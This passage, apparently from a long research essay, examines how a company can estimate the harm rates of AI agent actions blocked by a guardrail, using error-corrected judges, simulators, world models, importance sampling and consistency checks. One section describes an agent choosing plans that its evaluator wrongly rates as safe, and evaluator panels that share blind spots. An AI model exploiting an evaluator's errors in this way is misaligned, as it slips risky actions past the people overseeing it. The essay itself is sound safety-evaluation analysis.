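Defenders of proxies reply that many uses don't require a precise probability of harm. Suppose an audit finds that a judge flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and that ten of the company's 300 blocked actions would do harm. If the judge performs equally well on these, it will flag nine of the ten and about 15 of the others. An engineer could then find those nine by reviewing about 24 actions instead of 300. The false alarms would only take up the engineer's time, since the actions are already blocked.

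Known error rates also make it possible to correct an estimate. If t is the share of harmful actions that the judge flags, f the share of harmless ones and r the share of all actions, the rate of harm is

(r − f) / (t − f).

If the judge flagged 60 of the 300 blocked actions, r would be 20% and the estimated harm rate would be 17.6%, or about 53 actions. This works for common harms, but the estimate is sensitive to f, the judge's false-alarm rate. If f were 10% among blocked actions, the estimate would fall to 12.5%, and if f were 20%, it would fall to zero.

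Similar corrections exist for conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the cut-off that true labels would have given, if the analyst knows the rate of label errors. In the simplest case, a random draw replaces a fraction ε of the labels. Let G(t) be the share of scores at or below t with the noisy labels, and U(t) the share with labels drawn entirely at random. The share with true labels is then

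F(t) = [G(t) − ε × U(t)] / (1 − ε),

and the analyst can calculate everything on the right without a true label. The method assumes that, among cases with the same true label, errors are unrelated to the input. A judge that mostly misses harms that look routine violates this assumption.

Combining judges can also help with screening. Setia and colleagues' two judges agreed on 84% of the OS-Harm records. Accepting only the verdicts they agreed on gave an error rate of 15%, compared with 20% for accepting every verdict. A person could review the remaining cases.

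These uses still require an audit on cases similar to the ones they will be applied to. The company can check its judge against the 12 minor harms in its log. If the judge caught 11, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 62% to nearly 100%, which may be good enough for deciding what an engineer should read first. The judge's ranking needs checking too, since the unstable-angina model ranked untested patients in nearly the reverse order of their risk. The company has no cases of catastrophe on which to check either the catch rate or the ranking.

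## The view that simulators can supply the labels

A simulator is a program, hand-built or learned from data, that generates outcomes in place of the real world, so it can produce the catastrophes that the company's log lacks. The company could run each of its 300 blocked commands in a simulator a million times without risking real customer records. Unlike a judge, which only rates a proposal, a simulator computes what would follow from it, and an engineer can inspect each step. People who favour this approach accept that simulators make mistakes, but argue that they can measure the average mistake with a modest number of real trials and correct for it.

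In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted Veo, a model that generates video, to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. The team edited pictures of a workspace to add hazards, then let the robot's control program act inside the generated video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid without first moving a pair of scissors. The robot made the same mistakes when the team recreated both scenes with real props. Such a discovery shows that a harm is possible, but how often the harm would happen is harder to estimate because the simulator's frequencies may be wrong.

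### Correcting the simulated average

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for predictions of any quality, and simulated outcomes can serve as the predictions. It requires paired outcomes, which are cases with both a real outcome and a simulated one. With N simulated runs and n pairs, the estimated harm rate is

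(1/N) × Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)),

where f is the simulated outcome and Y is the real one. The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average real-minus-simulated difference among the pairs. If the simulator understates harm by two percentage points, the first term is two points too low on average, and the second adds them back.

Suppose a simulator produces harm in 2% of 10,000 runs. Among 200 pairs, harm occurs in 5% of the real trials but only 3% of the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%. Its 95% margin of error is approximately

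1.96 × √(V_pairs/200 + V_sim/10,000),

where V_pairs is the variance of the real-minus-simulated differences and V_sim is the variance of the simulated outcomes. The pairs contain ten real harms and six simulated ones. If all six simulated harms match real ones, the margin is about two percentage points, and the pairs account for 98% of the variance. Running the simulator a million times instead of 10,000 would only reduce the margin from 1.96 points to 1.94.

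The simulator also has to produce harm in the same cases where real harm occurs. The 200 real trials alone would give a margin of 3.0 points. With the simulator added, the margin is 3.1 points if only three of its six harms match real ones, and 3.9 if none do. A simulator that produces harm at roughly the right rate but in the wrong cases therefore makes the estimate less precise than the real trials alone.

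An analyst can avoid that loss by giving a weak simulator less weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of real labels needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between real and predicted outcomes. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the number of real labels needed by about half, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

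The basic method assumes that the pairs and the extra runs come from the same population, and that the simulator was fixed before anyone used the pairs. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that when the predictor was fitted to the same 200 labels that later corrected it, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87.1% of the time. Fitting on some labels and correcting with the others, in rotation, raised this to 94.0%. A company that tuned its simulator to match its log and then corrected it with the same log would make the same mistake.

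Rare harms can also make the margin of error unreliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops a related method for making better use of limited labels, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events. The formula above shows one way this can happen. If no pair contains a real or simulated harm, every difference is zero, so the pairs add nothing to the margin of error even when there are very few of them.

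### Savings in real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to robots under the name SureSim. To learn how well a robot arm would handle unfamiliar objects, they gathered about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each. They then tested the robot with the real objects on a table and with the models in a physics simulator. More than 2,100 other objects existed only as 3D models. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object.

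One control program, trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, had a correlation of 0.72 between its real and simulated scores. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated objects, SureSim cut the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. For a more general program, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was more than 20%. The R² rule predicts reductions of 52% and 35%. SureSim's reductions were smaller partly because it gives the simulator's scores full weight, however weak the correlation.

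When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of the general program's four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. Its results separated the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. Adding simulated runs also had a limit. In a check with up to 50,000 runs, the interval stopped narrowing within about 5,000. The extra objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the guarantee depends on the two collections being similar.

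SureSim needs a matching simulation for every real trial. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by training a model to predict a trial's result from its starting conditions. The training data can come from simulators, other places or earlier versions of the system. The method averages the model's predictions over many cases from the setting of interest, then adds the model's average error on real trials kept out of its training. To measure that error, it compares each real result with the model's prediction instead of a simulated outcome.

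Luo and colleagues tested their method on driving software, using a simulator in place of real roads. They had 200 results for a new version of the software and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions. Their method cut the variance of the new version's estimated performance by 38.4%. Without it, they would have needed about 325 results for the new version to get the same precision. In another test, using results from the United States cut the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15–20%. In a test of a real robot arm that stacked blocks, adding 5,000 simulated runs and photographs of 200 untried arrangements to 100 real runs consistently reduced the variance.

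This approach would suit a company that has replaced the model behind its agent. The company could train the predictor on the old model's 9,700 actions without counting them as evidence that the new model is safe. But Luo and colleagues stress that the cases used in the final estimate must come from the setting where the system will operate. They also leave the rare worst outcomes (tail risks) to future work.

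### Synthetic labels in conformal prediction

A similar correction works for conformal prediction when people have taken an action too rarely to provide many calibration cases. Farzaneh, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference*, consider a treatment that few patients received. The weighted method of Lei and Candès would calibrate on those few patients alone, which can produce very wide intervals. Farzaneh and colleagues also use the untreated patients:

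1. A generative model produces a synthetic label for each untreated patient, predicting the outcome under treatment.
2. For a given interval width, the analyst measures how often the intervals miss these synthetic labels.
3. Among treated patients, the analyst measures how often the intervals miss the real outcomes and how often they miss synthetic ones. The difference is the debiasing term, which the analyst adds to the miss rate from step 2.
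4. The analyst chooses the narrowest width for which an upper confidence limit on the corrected miss rate is no higher than α.

This example omits the propensity weights that make each group represent all patients. Suppose the intervals miss 8% of the synthetic labels for untreated patients. Among treated patients, they miss 7% of the synthetic labels and 10% of the real outcomes. The corrected miss rate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%, so an analyst with a target miss rate of 10% would have to widen the intervals.

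Farzaneh and colleagues tested the method on data about premature infants, about a fifth of whom had been in an early-childhood programme. The infants' characteristics were real but the outcomes were simulated, so they could check every interval. The target coverage was 85%. Calibrating on real labels alone gave an average interval width of 20.24. Synthetic labels reduced this to between 3.5 and 4.3, depending on the quality of the generative model. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, did nearly as well as the best specialised one, with a width of 3.9. Coverage fell below the target in 2–6% of runs. A competing method produced slightly narrower intervals in one setting, but missed the target in 42% of runs.

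The guarantee requires positivity and weakens quickly as the lowest propensity falls. The allowance for sampling error in step 4 is proportional to a constant greater than 2 divided by the lowest propensity. If that propensity is 1%, getting the allowance below five percentage points with 90% confidence requires more than 18 million real labels for the treatment. Farzaneh and colleagues list tighter bounds as future work, but no bound of this kind can help when the propensity is zero, because there are no real labels to correct the synthetic ones.

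### Learned world models as test environments

Engineers can spend months making a hand-built simulator resemble one real setting, so many robotics researchers now train world models on video instead. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model used for testing should preserve the success rates, risks and ranking of control programs. Quevedo, Liang and Yang made an early attempt in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025). Their model preserved the ranking, but they had difficulty simulating how objects respond to a robot's touch.

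Recent models match real success rates much more closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six control programs, each tested in the same 90 sessions. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of program and task, on which two other world models scored 0.33 and 0.67. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, based on 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones per program.

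However, correlation does not measure whether the success rates themselves are right. A simulator that halved every success rate would still have a perfect correlation of 1. The Veo simulator ranked eight control programs accurately, but its success rates were too low. Other world models make tasks too easy, including both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026). A program that always failed would appear to succeed 18% of the time, according to the line that *ProWorld* fits to its results. Adding examples of failure to the training data reduced that rate to 11%. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline model tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp. Further training cut the average error in success rates, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

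A high correlation across programs also doesn't mean that the simulator can predict individual trials, and the savings from pairing depend on individual trials. A simulator might correctly predict that one program fails twice as often as another without predicting which trials either will fail.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven world models reproduce failures. In the main experiments, five control programs attempted 20 tasks, and a physics simulator provided the reference results. On average, the world models misjudged the frequency of planning and execution errors by 16 to 34 percentage points. Rerunning the physics simulator gave a difference of only six points. The world model that best tracked overall success correlated with the simulator at 0.60 for success rates, but only 0.05 for the stage at which programs failed.

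Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced success. The world models understated the effect in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a program's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven world models predicted a 20-percentage-point decline, while four predicted an improvement. Zhang and colleagues chose these scenes because success changed sharply there, so the errors may be smaller elsewhere. But a guardrail needs accurate predictions at such points, where a small change makes a safe action harmful.

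For software agents, a world model can be a language model that predicts what a command would return or how a user would reply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models. After training on real interactions, some predict single steps in structured text environments with about 99% accuracy. But errors accumulate over longer tasks. If each step were independently right 99% of the time, a 50-step simulation would be free of errors only 61% of the time.

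Researchers check such models with the consistency ratio, the share of action sequences successful in simulation that also succeed in reality. Li and colleagues report that the ratio is high in structured environments but drops in open-ended ones. An equivalent ratio for safety would be almost meaningless for rare harms, because a simulator that never predicted harm would score nearly 100%.

Simulated users can also make an agent look better than it is. The survey describes a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks, in which many simulators were too polite and forgiving. Another study in the survey found that language models often fail to predict hidden side effects that spread through an organisation's systems. Such an error could make a command that destroys the customer records look harmless.

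### Making rare failures frequent

Even a perfect simulator needs many runs to measure a rare harm by simple counting. With n runs and a harm of probability p, the relative error is about 1/√(n × p). Measuring a one-in-1,000 event to within 1% therefore takes about ten million runs, as *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates. For self-driving cars, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines the target as

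P(f(X) ≤ γ),

where X is a traffic situation, f(X) is the shortest time to a collision during the simulated drive, and γ is a safety threshold.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for the change. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies it to cars that change lanes in front of an automated vehicle. If p(x) is the normal probability of a situation and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, each harmful run counts as p(x)/q(x) harms. These weights work like the propensity weights for logged decisions, except that the analyst chooses q.

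Suppose the company's agent can destroy the customer records only when the backup has failed, which is true for one proposal in 10,000. The company runs 1,000 simulations and makes the backup fail in half of them. The records are lost in 20 runs, all with a failed backup. Each loss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated probability of losing the records is

(20 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.000004,

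or four in a million. Without the change, the simulator would need 250,000 runs, on average, to produce a single loss.

The altered simulation must be able to produce every situation in which the harm could occur. If the agent could also destroy the records by revoking an encryption key, and the simulator had no encryption keys, the estimate would omit that way of causing the harm. The best choice of q would remove all sampling error, but *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that it requires knowing the probability that the analyst is trying to estimate.

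The result also depends on p. If the backup really fails for one proposal in 1,000, the true probability of losing the records is ten times the estimate, and further simulation cannot reveal the mistake. Badithela and colleagues raise this objection to importance sampling for self-driving cars, because the real mix of driving conditions is hard to reproduce in a simulator. The company can check how often its backup fails without risking any records, but it may have no safe way to check other causes.

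### Actions and harms without real outcomes

Real outcomes can correct a simulator only for the same kind of case. When an action is rarely taken, the few times it is taken can provide those outcomes. In the earlier randomised guardrail example, the agent executed 75 of 375 flagged actions, and three of the 75 did harm. Suppose a simulator predicts two of those three harms, raises no false alarms among the 75, and predicts nine harms among the 300 blocked actions. It missed one harm in 75 actions, or about four in 300, so the corrected estimate for the blocked actions is 13. If the simulator never raises false alarms, the 95% interval is about 9 to 31 harms, compared with 2 to 34 without the simulator.

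With the company's real guardrail, which blocks everything above a fixed threshold, the correction is impossible. The harm rate among blocked actions is

(simulated rate among blocked actions) + (average real-minus-simulated difference among blocked actions).

The company can calculate the first term to any precision, but it has no data on the second. It could use the difference found among executed actions, but only by assuming that the simulator is equally accurate for executed and unexecuted actions. That assumption is hard to justify if the simulator learned only from executed actions. Testing the guardrail against such a simulator could also hide mistakes they share.

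Harms that have never occurred raise the same problem even for executed actions. Suppose the company replays all 9,700 of them in the simulator and again finds no catastrophe. By the rule of three, the simulator could still miss a real catastrophe in up to 0.031% of such actions. The log alone gave the same upper limit, and more simulated runs cannot lower it. To claim a lower rate, the company needs a reason beyond the pairs of simulated and real outcomes to trust the simulator, such as knowing that it runs the same software as the real system.

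## Whether a model can be calibrated against labels it generated

A company with no real outcomes for its blocked actions can still produce a calibration chart for them by having a model generate outcomes and comparing these with the guardrail's probabilities. The chart's usefulness depends on how the generated outcomes relate to the model under test and to the real world.

### Labels drawn from the model itself

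In the simplest case, one model supplies both the probabilities and the labels. It gives an action the probability f(X), and a random draw then labels the action harmful with exactly that probability. Write Ỹ for the generated label. Among all actions with the same f(X), the expected share labelled harmful is f(X), so

P(Ỹ = 1 | f(X)) = f(X).

This is the definition of perfect calibration, and it holds for any model whatever. The real outcome Y does not appear in it.

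Suppose 5% of the blocked actions would do harm, but the model assigns each a 0.1% probability of harm. If the model generates a million labels, about 1,000 will indicate harm, and the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate will run from about 0.094% to 0.106%. This seems to confirm the model's figure precisely, although the true rate is 50 times as high.

A hundred real outcomes would be far more informative about the true rate of harm than a million self-generated labels. If five of the hundred were harmful, that result would be about 2.6 million times as likely under a rate of 5% as under 0.1%. For self-generated labels the ratio is exactly 1, so they provide no evidence about the true rate, because the model generates the same labels with the same probability whatever that rate is.

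Conformal prediction fails in the same way. When calibrated on these labels for 99% coverage, it gives every action the prediction set {no harm}. That set covers 99.9% of the generated labels but only 95% of the real outcomes.

Training on such labels does not correct the model either. If a share q of the labels are harmful, the average slope of the usual training loss at a stated probability p is

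(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

Self-generated labels make q equal to p, so the slope is zero and training on them should not change the model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about language models, but finds that self-training makes them overconfident in practice. Most of the effect came from fitting each generated answer twice, and the rest from a sampler that left out unlikely answers. The second cause would be serious for a guardrail, because a sampler that kept only the most likely 95% of outcomes would never generate a harm given a 0.1% probability, and retraining would push that estimate towards zero.

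Some developers train a model on its own most common answer instead of a random one. This can help at first if the most common answer is usually right. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained this way improved briefly and then deteriorated rapidly, as its labels became less accurate and reinforced its mistakes. Removing the wrong labels kept training stable, but the researchers needed the true answers to identify those labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more optimistic and tries to explain when majority votes can replace verification, though it cites cases where the consensus was wrong and the model lost the correct answer.

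### Labels from a separate simulator

If the labels come from a separate simulator, the model can fail the calibration test. A guardrail that predicts a 0.1% chance of harm will look badly calibrated if the simulator produces harm in 5% of runs. But passing the test shows only that the guardrail's predictions match the simulator's harm rates.

The total variation distance limits how much a pass can mislead. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With P for the simulated distribution of cases and outcomes and Q for the real one,

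TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Conformal calibration on simulated cases produces a cut-off. Once the cut-off is fixed, "the prediction set contains the outcome" is a single event, so its real probability can be lower than its simulated probability by at most TV(P, Q). Averaging over simulated calibration sets gives

real coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof. The loss can be as large as the bound allows. In the example above, the distance is 5% − 0.1% = 4.9 points, and coverage drops by exactly that amount, from 99.9% to 95%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general bound that also applies when the calibration cases differ from one another. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) reports that comparing only how often the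 scores fall below each possible cut-off usually gives a tighter bound.

In one example, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) used data to estimate the distance between simulation and reality at about 0.129. At that distance, 90% coverage in simulation guarantees only 77.1% coverage in reality. No calibration on simulated cases could guarantee more than 87.1% unless every prediction set included every outcome. A simulator much closer to reality can still miss a rare harm. If a catastrophe follows one real action in 10,000 and the simulator never produces it, the distance may be only 0.0001.

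The simulator cannot measure this distance, because its runs look the same whatever the real distribution is. Correia and Louizos therefore use real cases without labels. For each case, they compute the conformal score of every possible outcome, and the true score must lie between the lowest and the highest. The company could do this for its 300 blocked proposals. But for a yes-or-no harm that the model considers unlikely, the range runs from every action being harmless to every action being harmful, which is the same as the worst-case bound. Correia and Louizos also offer a narrower range, whose two ends come from labels drawn at random and labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. In their tests, the true value usually fell within this range, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

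The loss of coverage can be large in practice. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, studied a program that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. Real labelled pictures from orbit are very scarce, so developers train such programs on computer-generated ones. Dolgov calibrated 90% prediction regions on 1,000 synthetic images, and they covered about 90% of other synthetic images. On photographs of a physical mock-up, the orientation regions for the most accurate versions of the program covered 21–38% of cases under diffuse light and 9–15% under a harsh lamp that imitated the sun.

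Under the harsh lamp, the distance between synthetic and real cases must therefore have been at least about 0.75. To restore 90% coverage there, the regions for one version would have had to include about 78% of all possible orientations. Dolgov used a deliberately simple program, and better methods make smaller errors on real images, but the synthetic test did not reveal the problem.

### What simulated tests can establish

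Simulated data can show whether a program computes what its designers intended. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe such a test for Bayesian models, building on a 2006 method by Cook, Gelman and Rubin:

1. Draw a value of the unknown quantity, such as a harm rate, from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
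3. Give the dataset to the inference program and take L random draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the L draws are below the value from step 1.
5. Repeat this many times and plot the counts.

If the program is correct, the original value and the L draws all come from the same posterior, given the simulated data, so every count from 0 to L is equally likely. With nine draws, for example, each of the ten possible counts should occur in about 10% of repetitions. An excess of counts at both ends means the computed posteriors are too narrow, and an excess in the middle means they are too wide.

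This test draws its harm rates from the prior rather than from real data. If the prior favours rates near one in a million and the real rate is one in 1,000, a correct program will still pass. Talts and colleagues say the test checks only the computation. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) say in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that it cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that generated the real data.

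A program that ignores its data and returns draws from the prior can pass the usual version of the check, because the original value also came from the prior and so the counts are still uniform. Modrák and colleagues show how to catch this fault by also comparing quantities that depend on the data, such as how probable the data are under each draw.

The test is still useful for checking how well a guardrail's neural network approximates a Bayesian posterior.

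Testing the simulator itself requires real observations. In a posterior predictive check, an analyst fits the model to real data, simulates new data from the fitted model and checks whether the real data are typical of the simulated data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as one of the few checks that can detect a wrong simulator, but warns that passing it is not enough. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) recommends first checking whether the real observations fall within the range of the simulated ones. The company can run both checks only on executed actions.

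### Checking predictions against each other

Some mistakes can be detected without any outcomes, because predictions can contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) test models against rules of this kind in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board, even though this made no difference to the game.

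These checks also work for blocked actions, because the company doesn't have to run the commands. Suppose it counts the loss of any customer file as harm. If a guardrail assigns a 2% chance of harm to deleting one file but 1% to deleting the whole folder that contains it, at least one of those estimates must be wrong.

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because any coherent set of probabilities passes. A guardrail that gives an action a 0.1% chance of harm and a 99.9% chance of no harm is consistent, and so is one that gives 5% and 95%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass several of their checks.

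Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent language models tended to be more accurate. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Violations of other rules correlated less strongly with error. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better models may simply do better on both measures, and when the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve.

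In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with a second language model trained to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind them. It reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the accuracy score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3%, but they needed resolved events to measure the improvement in accuracy. Simple checks may also be too easy to separate good forecasters from bad ones, since most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two of them.

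### Warnings from other sciences

Mathematicians who reconstruct hidden objects from measurements call a similar mistake the "inverse crime", a term David Colton and Rainer Kress used in their work on inferring an object's shape from the waves it scatters. The mistake is to generate test data with the same numerical model that the reconstruction method uses. The model's approximations then cancel out, and the method looks better than it would on real measurements. Researchers usually avoid this by generating the data with a different, more detailed model and adding noise. This test is fairer, but it cannot expose an effect that both models leave out.

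Statisticians who work with computer simulations treat the simulator's error as an unknown quantity in its own right. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed this in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), where "calibration" means adjusting a simulator's settings to fit data. In simplified form, their equation is

real measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where η(x, θ) is the simulator's output in situation x with settings θ. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even at the best settings. Testing a simulator on its own output amounts to assuming that δ(x) is zero everywhere.

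Real measurements can be used to estimate δ(x), but mainly for situations like those already observed. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014, with a simple example, that ignoring the discrepancy makes estimates biased and overconfident. When they included it, they could recover the true settings only by adding realistic prior knowledge about it. Including it was enough to correct predictions within the range of the data, but the company's blocked actions all lie outside that range.

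In his study, Dolgov guessed what the discrepancy would be. He varied the brightness and contrast of the synthetic training images and added blur, noise and artificial glare, hoping to prepare the program for harsh sunlight. In the most accurate versions of the program, this reduced the average orientation error under diffuse light from 1.17 to 0.99 radians, with an improvement in every training run. Under the harsh lamp, any change was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

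Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued more broadly in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system to be true, even with real data. Influences from outside the model can always affect the system, different models can fit the same observations, and two errors can cancel. Agreement with observations can support a model only by degrees. This is a good reason not to treat a simulator's match with 200 real trials as proof that it is correct. But those trials could have contradicted the simulator, which its own output could not do.

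### Errors that agents and evaluators share

A company might avoid using one model for everything by having a world model predict outcomes, a language model judge them and a third model act as the agent. If all three learned from similar data, they may have the same blind spots. Suppose each evaluator's score is

true risk + c + eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the individual error of evaluator j and c is an error they all share. Averaging many evaluators reduces the individual errors but leaves c unchanged. Their disagreement doesn't reveal c either, because it shifts every score equally. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about panels of language-model judges.

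Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 2.18, and with the same correlation no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

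Choosing more varied judges has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

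An agent that searches for actions its evaluator rates as safe makes the problem worse, even if the evaluator has no overall bias. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, each with a true 5% chance of harm, and chooses the one with the lowest estimated chance. The evaluator's errors in log-odds average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen plan appears to have only a 0.2% chance of harm.

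If the company then tests the plan in the evaluator's own world model, harm will occur in 0.2% of runs and the estimate will look perfectly calibrated. A second evaluator with independent errors would, on average, put the risk near its true value. If its errors instead had a correlation of 0.39 with the first evaluator's, it would typically put the risk at about 1.5%, less than a third of the true figure.

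An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases an agent will select. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically, and that the model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system it evaluates. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from simulated feedback, states that a confidently wrong model can be worse than having no model.

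*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can limit the damage by keeping simulated sequences short, estimating the model's uncertainty and regularly returning to real experience.

### Whether all measurement depends on a model

A defender of simulated labels can reply that all measurement depends on theory, as philosophers of science have argued since Pierre Duhem in the early twentieth century. A mercury thermometer measures temperature only if mercury expands in a known way. The company's own harm labels depend on monitoring software built on assumptions about what a lost file looks like. By this argument, scientists who accept readings that depend on a theory of the instrument have no principled reason to reject outcomes that depend on a theory of computer systems.

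The premise is right, but it doesn't justify self-generated labels, as radiocarbon dating shows. Researchers first calculated radiocarbon dates by assuming that the level of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere had always been the same. Counting tree rings relies on a different assumption, that a tree adds one ring a year. When researchers applied both methods to the same wood, they found that radiocarbon dates for samples about 7,000 years old were several centuries too young. They then used the tree rings to correct the radiocarbon dates.

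Two theory-dependent methods could correct each other because a mistake in one did not produce the same mistake in the other. A thermometer's reading likewise depends on the room's temperature as well as on a theory of how mercury expands, but a self-generated label depends only on the model and a random draw. The defence does support using a simulator whose workings people have tested separately, since its output then carries information from those tests.

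### Evidence that can contradict the model

Paired outcomes remove the circularity most directly, because they measure the simulator's error and let an analyst correct for it. They are most informative when the simulator predicts in advance the results of a kind of action nobody has tried, so that nobody could have tuned it to the answers. Suppose the company takes 20 blocked commands that affect only backed-up files, records the simulator's estimate of a 0.1% chance of harm for each, and runs them. The chance of seeing any harm is 2% if the estimate is right and 64% if the true rate is 5%.

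When a command is too dangerous to run, the company may be able to test the parts of the mechanism separately. Suppose a blocked command would destroy customer records only if a link in the folder led to the live database and the backup also failed. In the company's logs, 2% of such folders contain a link to the live database, and 5% of its practice restorations from backup have failed. If the two are independent, the probability of losing the records is 2% × 5% = 0.1%.

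That figure is based on real outcomes, although nobody has ever run the command. It also depends on the assumptions that the two failures are unrelated and that the command cannot do harm in any other way. An engineer can examine both assumptions. If the command would also delete the backup, the probability is 2%.

A second simulator can also help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose neither simulator raises false alarms. The first predicts harm from 20 of the 300 blocked actions, and the second from 18, including 12 that the first also flagged. The first has found 12 of the second's 18, or two-thirds. If it finds the same share of all harmful actions, there are 20 ÷ (2/3) = 30 in total. Together the simulators have found 26 of these and missed about four.

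The calculation fails if both simulators miss the same harms. If neither simulator includes encryption keys, and another 30 blocked actions would do harm by revoking them, both sets of predictions will be unchanged and the estimate will still be 30. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that estimates of this kind typically assume that models' errors are independent and fail when models share errors. Agreement within an ensemble therefore can't replace real outcomes. The company could test whether the two simulators tend to miss the same harms, but only on actions whose real outcomes it already knows.

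## Whether accuracy on observed events carries over to rare harms

Checking a guardrail or a simulator against known outcomes mostly tests it on common events. The company's log contains 12 minor harms and no catastrophes. Trusting a predictor's figure for catastrophes therefore means assuming that its accuracy on frequent, mild or short-term events carries over to rare, severe or distant ones. Using surrogate endpoints relies on a similar assumption, as does inferring a low death rate from Waymo's low rate of serious injuries.

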